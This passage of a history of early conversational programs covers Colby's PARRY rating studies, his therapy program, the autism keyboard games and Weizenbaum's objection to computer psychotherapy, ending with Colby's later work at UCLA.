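If a program can pass a test while ignoring the conversation, passing it is very weak evidence for a theory of paranoia. Colby and Hilf also objected that the test didn't show them what to improve.

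### The rating studies and Colby's critics

Colby's group preferred to ask judges for ratings on several dimensions. In the 1973 study they sent pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists, and about 40 judges rated each of twelve traits. PARRY scored significantly higher than the patients on anger, mistrust, suspiciousness, bizarreness, thought disorder (disorganised thinking) and failure to understand language. The patients scored higher on delusions, 3.06 to PARRY's 1.51. Scores on the other five traits, including fear and depression, did not differ significantly. The judges' ratings therefore distinguished PARRY from the patients, even though judges in the earlier study could not say which was the machine.

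Colby used the ratings to answer one of the objections he collected in "Ten Criticisms of PARRY", that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its authors had written paranoid replies for it. He called this "a weighty criticism" because, if true, it would make the theory and rules superfluous. He answered that a program still has to choose the right reply, and that a version that chose at random did worse. He reported that judges rated thought disorder at 5.94 for the random version, 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for patients.

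Those three figures come from two studies with different judges. The judges who gave PARRY 3.78 gave the patients in their transcripts 2.29, a difference of about 1.5 points. The random version scored about 3 points above the patients in its study. PARRY's advantage over random replies was statistically significant for thought disorder and bizarreness, but not for failure to understand language.

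The selection rules did make a difference, as Colby said, but they include keyword matching and keeping track of the topic, which any conversation program needs. A better test of the theory would compare PARRY with a version that kept those rules but had no fear, anger or mistrust. The strong and weak versions do not provide this comparison because they also differ in whether they have delusions about the Mafia.

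Another objection was that PARRY created an illusion of knowledge, because people who saw it answer a few questions well assumed that it could answer many others. Colby replied that the program modelled being paranoid, being a patient and being a person, and he admitted that it failed at the third. He did not think adding facts would solve the problem, because earlier belief models and theorem-proving programs had sometimes got worse as they stored more information.

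The comprehension ratings support the critics on this point. On a scale from 0 to 9, PARRY's score rose from 5.25 to 5.48 in the second version, closing only about a tenth of the gap with patients, who scored 7.42. Colby's published memo gives the significance of the improvement as "the 0.05% level", or a 1 in 2,000 chance of a gain at least that large if there were no real difference. This may be a slip for the more usual 0.05 level, or 1 in 20. The study behind the figures had not yet appeared when he cited it.

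Critics also pointed out that PARRY could behave like a paranoid patient even if its internal processes were different. Colby agreed, calling this a truism of artificial intelligence. He regarded the program's mechanisms as plausible guesses about processes that nobody could observe directly, and thought they should be judged by their predictions and usefulness. Even if these guesses were wrong, students could practise interviewing PARRY before they met patients, and learn which remarks make a patient withhold information or break off the conversation.

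In 1971 Colby and colleagues had proposed a harder test of the theory itself, which was to find a treatment that changed the model's behaviour and then see whether it worked on patients. Under the humiliation theory, desensitising people to humiliation should make them less paranoid, so this was one candidate treatment. Therapists had already used desensitisation successfully against anxiety, but in 1974 Colby could only suggest that clinicians evaluate its use against humiliation.

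## Programs for patients, Weizenbaum's objection and the move to UCLA

PARRY could at best have led to a treatment indirectly. Colby also worked on programs for patients to use themselves, starting before he joined McCarthy's laboratory.

### The 1966 therapy program and ELIZA

Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966), in *A computer method of psychotherapy*, described a program meant to help people through typed conversation. Patients could type whatever they liked, and the program tried to answer as a psychotherapist might, with questions, rephrasings and an occasional interpretation. They called the paper a preliminary communication and conceded that the program needed more work before clinics could use it. Because many people could share one computer, they thought a finished system might handle several hundred patients an hour in hospitals that were short of therapists. Human therapists would help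 to design and run it, and each would reach far more patients. The estimate concerns only how many patients a shared computer could serve, and is not evidence that they would get better.

A month earlier, Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had published a similar program. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program looks for keywords in what a person types. A keyword triggers a rule that splits the sentence into parts, and another rule builds a reply from them. For example, the rule for "I am" might keep whatever follows and put "How long have you been" in front of it. After swapping "my" for "your", the program would turn "I am afraid of my boss" into "How long have you been afraid of your boss?" It needs no knowledge of bosses or fear to do this. A therapist was a convenient character for such a program because therapists often turn a remark back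 on the patient without seeming ignorant.

Weizenbaum and Colby already knew each other. The historian Pamela McCorduck, quoted in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), says that Edward Feigenbaum introduced them when Weizenbaum was becoming interested in language. Weizenbaum went to MIT in 1963 and wrote a simple question-answering program there. He and Colby later quarrelled over credit for ELIZA. Their papers appeared in January and February 1966, but these dates do not show who first thought of a computer therapist, because the two men had been in touch well before either paper. Weizenbaum was studying conversation between people and machines and never tried ELIZA in a clinic, while Colby wanted to treat patients.

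### Keyboard games for children who did not speak

Colby's work on a program for autistic children began at about the same time. In *Remarks on the Treatment of Nonspeaking Childhood Autism*, Colby (1973) said it had begun about seven years earlier. He wrote the remarks for a lunch in Honolulu on 5 May 1973, where he received the Frieda Fromm-Reichmann Award for the work. The award was for research in schizophrenia, although Colby warned in his speech against confusing autism with childhood schizophrenia. He credited his wife, Maxine Colby, as well as Horace Enea, David Smith and Malcolm Newey, with years of effort each, which explains at least part of Newey's role in the group.

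The group hypothesized that these children's main difficulty was processing symbols of any kind, including gestures and drawings as well as words. It shaped the treatment around the observations that autistic children who did not speak had a poor outlook and that many of them would play with machines for hours while ignoring people.

The child sat or stood at a keyboard and screen, with the computer out of sight elsewhere in the building. In one game, pressing the H key put an H on the screen while a recorded voice said "H". In another, the same key produced a running horse and the sound of hooves. The system held more than 1,000 such combinations, in games ranging from single letters to words and expressions. The child controlled what happened, and the machine always responded the same way, without the impatience a person might show.

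An adult "sitter" stayed with the child, offered encouragement and tried not to interfere. Other therapists at the time rewarded children with sweets or food, but Colby thought such rewards distracted them and discouraged exploration. He also believed many of the children had given up on language after failing at it repeatedly, so he wanted a toy they could not fail at. In his view, they withdrew from people because speech overwhelmed them. He had noticed that a nonspeaking child would often climb into the lap of a visitor who kept quiet.

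*The Rationale for Computer-Based Treatment of Language Difficulties in Nonspeaking Autistic Children* (Colby, 1973), a draft paper from the same month, applied the hypothesis to pronouns. Some autistic children call themselves "you", and some clinicians took this as a sign that the children lacked a sense of self. Colby argued that they were echoing what everyone called them and had not grasped the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. In his experience, autistic children distinguished themselves from others very clearly, as any adult would find by trying to make one do something against his will.

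Colby counted a child as improved if the child began to use speech voluntarily to communicate with other people. He did not claim that the method produced normal pronunciation, grammar or comprehension. The draft paper gives these results:

| Nonspeaking children | Treated | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 17 | 13 |
| Schizophrenic | 2 | 0 |
| Brain-damaged | 2 | 1 |
| With expressive aphasia (difficulty producing language) | 3 | 0 |
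| All | 24 | 14 |

The rate is 76 per cent for the autistic children and 58 per cent for all 24. In March 1971 McCarthy and colleagues had reported linguistic improvement in 80 per cent of eighteen children. Eighty per cent of eighteen is 14.4, so the count was probably 14 or 15. It is unclear why the series had shrunk to seventeen by 1973. The earlier total may have included children with other conditions, or the group may have revised a diagnosis, since Colby found autism and aphasia hard to tell apart at first.

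There was no control group, so nobody knows how many of these children would have begun to speak over the same period without the machine. Colby did not choose his patients at random, so they may have had better prospects than nonspeaking children in general, whose poor outlook makes 80 per cent look impressive. He called his rate the best in the literature, but the other rates came from different children, whom other clinicians had judged by their own standards. The clinicians and parents who judged the progress of Colby's patients presumably knew that the children had been treated. The sitter's attention may have helped as much as the keyboard did. Colby called the treatment "a shotgun prescription" with unclear active ingredients, and thought the sample too small for firm conclusions. The 80 per cent figure cannot show that the program caused the children's progress, but many of them improved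 while using it, which would have justified a controlled trial.

The autistic children who took to the machine may have had better prospects to begin with, which could be another explanation for the success rate. None of those who failed to improve had shown any interest in the machine. The staff spent weeks and months holding reluctant children at the keyboard and pressing the keys for them, against their own principle of free play. This never worked, and it seems inconsistent with Colby's description of the method as "zero-risk". The group also failed with every child who had developed language normally until the second year and then stopped talking.

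In *The Objective Measurement of Nonspeaking Childrens' Interactions with a Computer-Controlled Program* (1974), Colby and Kraemer tried to measure progress without relying on anyone's opinion. Earl Sacerdoti, a graduate student, wrote a program that recorded every key a child pressed in the simplest game, the exact time, and whether the computer played the sound. When a child pressed several keys in quick succession, only the first made a sound, so a child who kept doing this was ignoring the voice.

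Colby and Kraemer compared fifteen normal children aged from 17 months to 10 years. The older ones repeated the same key less and had fewer stretches without sound. From this they derived a formula for the age, in years, at which a normal child would play in a given way:

age level = 0.960 − 1.91 × log(1 − S + 0.809 × G)

S is the share of runs that consist of a single press, where a run is a series of presses of the same key. G is the number of silent stretches divided by the total number of presses. Colby and Kraemer do not specify the type of logarithm, but natural logarithms give plausible ages:

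| S | G | Age level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.2 years |

One autistic eight-year-old boy played much like a normal child of 17 months. Another, a ten-year-old called D., performed slightly better than a normal three-year-old. His language had improved markedly during two years of treatment, but the group was not yet recording keystrokes then, so it had no baseline. Colby and Kraemer had no complete record of any autistic child who improved. They did have records of several failures, in which the last sessions looked like the first. This made the measure more useful for deciding when to stop treatment than for proving that it worked. It also measured play at a keyboard, which a child could improve with practice alone. Colby and Kraemer accepted that a child's play might become more normal without a gain in speech, or the reverse, though they had not yet seen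 either.

Some people Colby had met thought autistic children were already too interested in machines and that the program would make them more like robots. He answered that some children could become "more human" by learning language from a machine, because they found it easier to accept than talking people. He took the objection about cost more seriously. Few clinics could afford a million-dollar computer, but he thought one costing a few thousand dollars would be enough.

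### Interviewing through a machine

In Franklin Hilf's machine-mediated interviewing, both the interviewer and the patient were human. McCarthy and colleagues list two memos on the technique from March 1970. In one, Colby, Hilf and William Hall described a mute hospital patient who took part in seven typed interviews and began to speak after the fifth. They recommended the technique for patients who could not manage an ordinary interview. The case is encouraging, but the patient might have recovered his speech anyway, or responded to the regular attention.

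Typing also removes tone of voice, facial expression and gesture, which psychiatrists normally rely on. This made typed interviews suitable for testing PARRY, because the interviewer, like the program, had only words to go on.

### Weizenbaum's objection

Weizenbaum argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people should not give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. He wrote the book partly because of how people reacted to ELIZA. He was shocked that Colby, a psychiatrist, could seriously propose automating part of psychotherapy.

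Weizenbaum's argument applies even to highly intelligent computers. He wrote in the book that he saw no way to put a limit on the intelligence a computer might reach. But he concluded that this intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer would learn about the world differently than a person does. He opposed using computers as substitutes for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love".

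In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) applied this to therapy. He argued that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanises them. Surgeons need some detachment to cut into living flesh, he wrote, but many end up seeing everyone, including themselves, as objects. He thought patients should never have to see themselves that way, and feared that therapy by computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". Evidence of cures would not have satisfied him. He pointed out that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, but harms the patient.

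Weizenbaum thought machine therapy would also harm the wider culture by changing people's idea of what it means to be human. In a passage quoted in David Berry's *The Limits of Computation*, he blamed computers for amplifying existing pressures towards "an ever more mechanistic image" of man. Researchers could test his claim about patients by studying how people see themselves before and after such therapy, but his claim about culture would be far harder to test. In his reply to McCarthy, he presented the claim about patients as a fear and the claim about culture as a belief, and offered no evidence for either.

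Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, replied to Weizenbaum that treating people as less than whole persons is sometimes desirable, as when voters are anonymous. Bruce Buchanan worked on Heuristic DENDRAL at Stanford, so he was defending his own field. His example shows that Weizenbaum's principle needs limits, but therapy is so unlike voting that it does little to defend a computer therapist. His point about research was stronger. Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce projects with irreversible side effects that they could not entirely foresee, and Buchanan replied that almost any interesting work might have such effects. He also criticised Weizenbaum's view that a decision to stop dangerous research needs no explanation, arguing that the public cannot make informed decisions without reasons.

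Buchanan preferred programs that could explain their reasoning to competent people, who would remain free to overrule them. That would suit a doctor using a program as a tool, but it offers less protection to a patient alone with a therapy program, who may be in no state to judge its advice.

McCarthy's review, "An Unreasonable Book", was much harsher. He thought computer therapy would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science was capable of it. He and Weizenbaum agreed that psychotherapy was sometimes worthwhile, and that computers should not do things that nobody should do. They disagreed about whether a task could be right for a person and still wrong for a computer that got the same results. McCarthy also traced the book to "new left" politics, and Weizenbaum called this "argument by irrelevant political association". That September, Weizenbaum (1976) told Buchanan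 that McCarthy seemed disinclined to change his review. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, another Stanford reviewer, had revised his, apparently in part because of Weizenbaum's comments.

According to a memoir in the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, Colby replied that nobody was available to listen to these patients, and asked whether they should therefore be left in anguish. He had also argued in the 1960s that herding thousands of people into mental hospitals was dehumanising, and that computers might allow more individual treatment. In his reply, Colby compared the program with no treatment, whereas Weizenbaum had a human therapist in mind. The reply is persuasive only if the program helps and the patient has no alternative, and a cheap program could itself give hospitals a reason to hire fewer therapists.

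Neither Colby nor Weizenbaum could cite a controlled trial of a program that conversed freely. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues reported such a trial with 210 adults. Using a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety more than being on a waiting list did. This result supports Colby's case for patients who would otherwise get no treatment, but the trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist or test Weizenbaum's fear about self-image.

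### From Stanford to UCLA

In the spring of 1974 Colby still seemed to be planning for a larger group at Stanford. In *SUMEX*, a memorandum to Lederberg dated 15 March, Colby (1974) asked to use the medical school's SUMEX computer. He described a project of 10 to 12 people working on the understanding of English, paranoia, diagnostic interviewing and the treatment of autistic children. The 1969 budget had included eight people.

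He gave two reasons for the request. The AI laboratory's computer was so busy that his group could not get enough done, and the laboratory was six miles from the medical school, which made it almost impossible for medical students and trainee psychiatrists to take part. *Recent Research in Artificial Intelligence* (1974), the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's progress report for the year to July, supports the first complaint, describing the machine as "chronically overloaded". Colby also wrote that the ARPA network would soon be using LISP70, the group's new programming language. Tesler, one of its three designers, had left for Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto by the time the progress report appeared.

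Colby moved to UCLA that year as a professor of psychiatry. According to the University of California's memorial, Louis Jolyon West, who chaired the psychiatry department and directed the Neuropsychiatric Institute, had invited him. The memorial does not explain why he accepted, but one possible reason, based on the memorandum, is that a post in a psychiatry department would bring him closer to the doctors and trainees he had wanted to involve at Stanford.

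William Faught and Roger Parkison, who had worked on the later version of PARRY, continued the research with Colby at UCLA. His laboratory there, the Algorithmic Laboratory of Higher Mental Functions, kept part of the Stanford project's name. A few years later he received a joint appointment in computer science.

One UCLA project, the Intelligent Speech Prosthesis, was a speech aid for people with aphasia, who have trouble finding or producing words. It combined a small Cromemco computer with a Votrax voice synthesiser. Users entered whatever they could recall of a word's sound or meaning, and the program helped them find the word and spoke it aloud. A later version ran on an early notebook computer that UCLA had built. Colby also returned to the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis in a 1983 work with James Spar and to psychoanalysis in a 1988 work with Robert Stoller.

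Colby and his son Peter wrote "Overcoming Depression", a program that delivered a form of cognitive-behavioural therapy and included conversation in ordinary English. They founded a company, Malibu Artificial Intelligence Works, in 1989 and continued to develop and sell the program until Colby's death in 2001. In *Human-Computer Conversation in A Cognitive Therapy Program*, Colby still introduced himself as a psychiatrist who wanted computers to conduct psychotherapy, despite Weizenbaum's objection, and cited the 1966 paper first.

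### What the others did next

Schank's group finished MARGIE, a program that understood English, drew inferences and generated replies. In 1974 he moved to Yale, where he and his students wrote programs that understood stories. Tesler helped develop the cut, copy and paste commands at Xerox and later worked for Apple. Smith completed a Stanford doctorate in 1975 on Pygmalion, a system for programming with pictures, then worked on the icons of the Xerox Star computer. Enea co-founded Heuristics, a company that sold speech-recognition equipment to computer hobbyists. Hilf wrote a paper for a July 1974 conference in Jerusalem on how computers could support welfare, health and education services in developing countries. Weber, by then Sylvia Weber Russell, published work in 1976 on how a computer could understand verbs used as metaphors.
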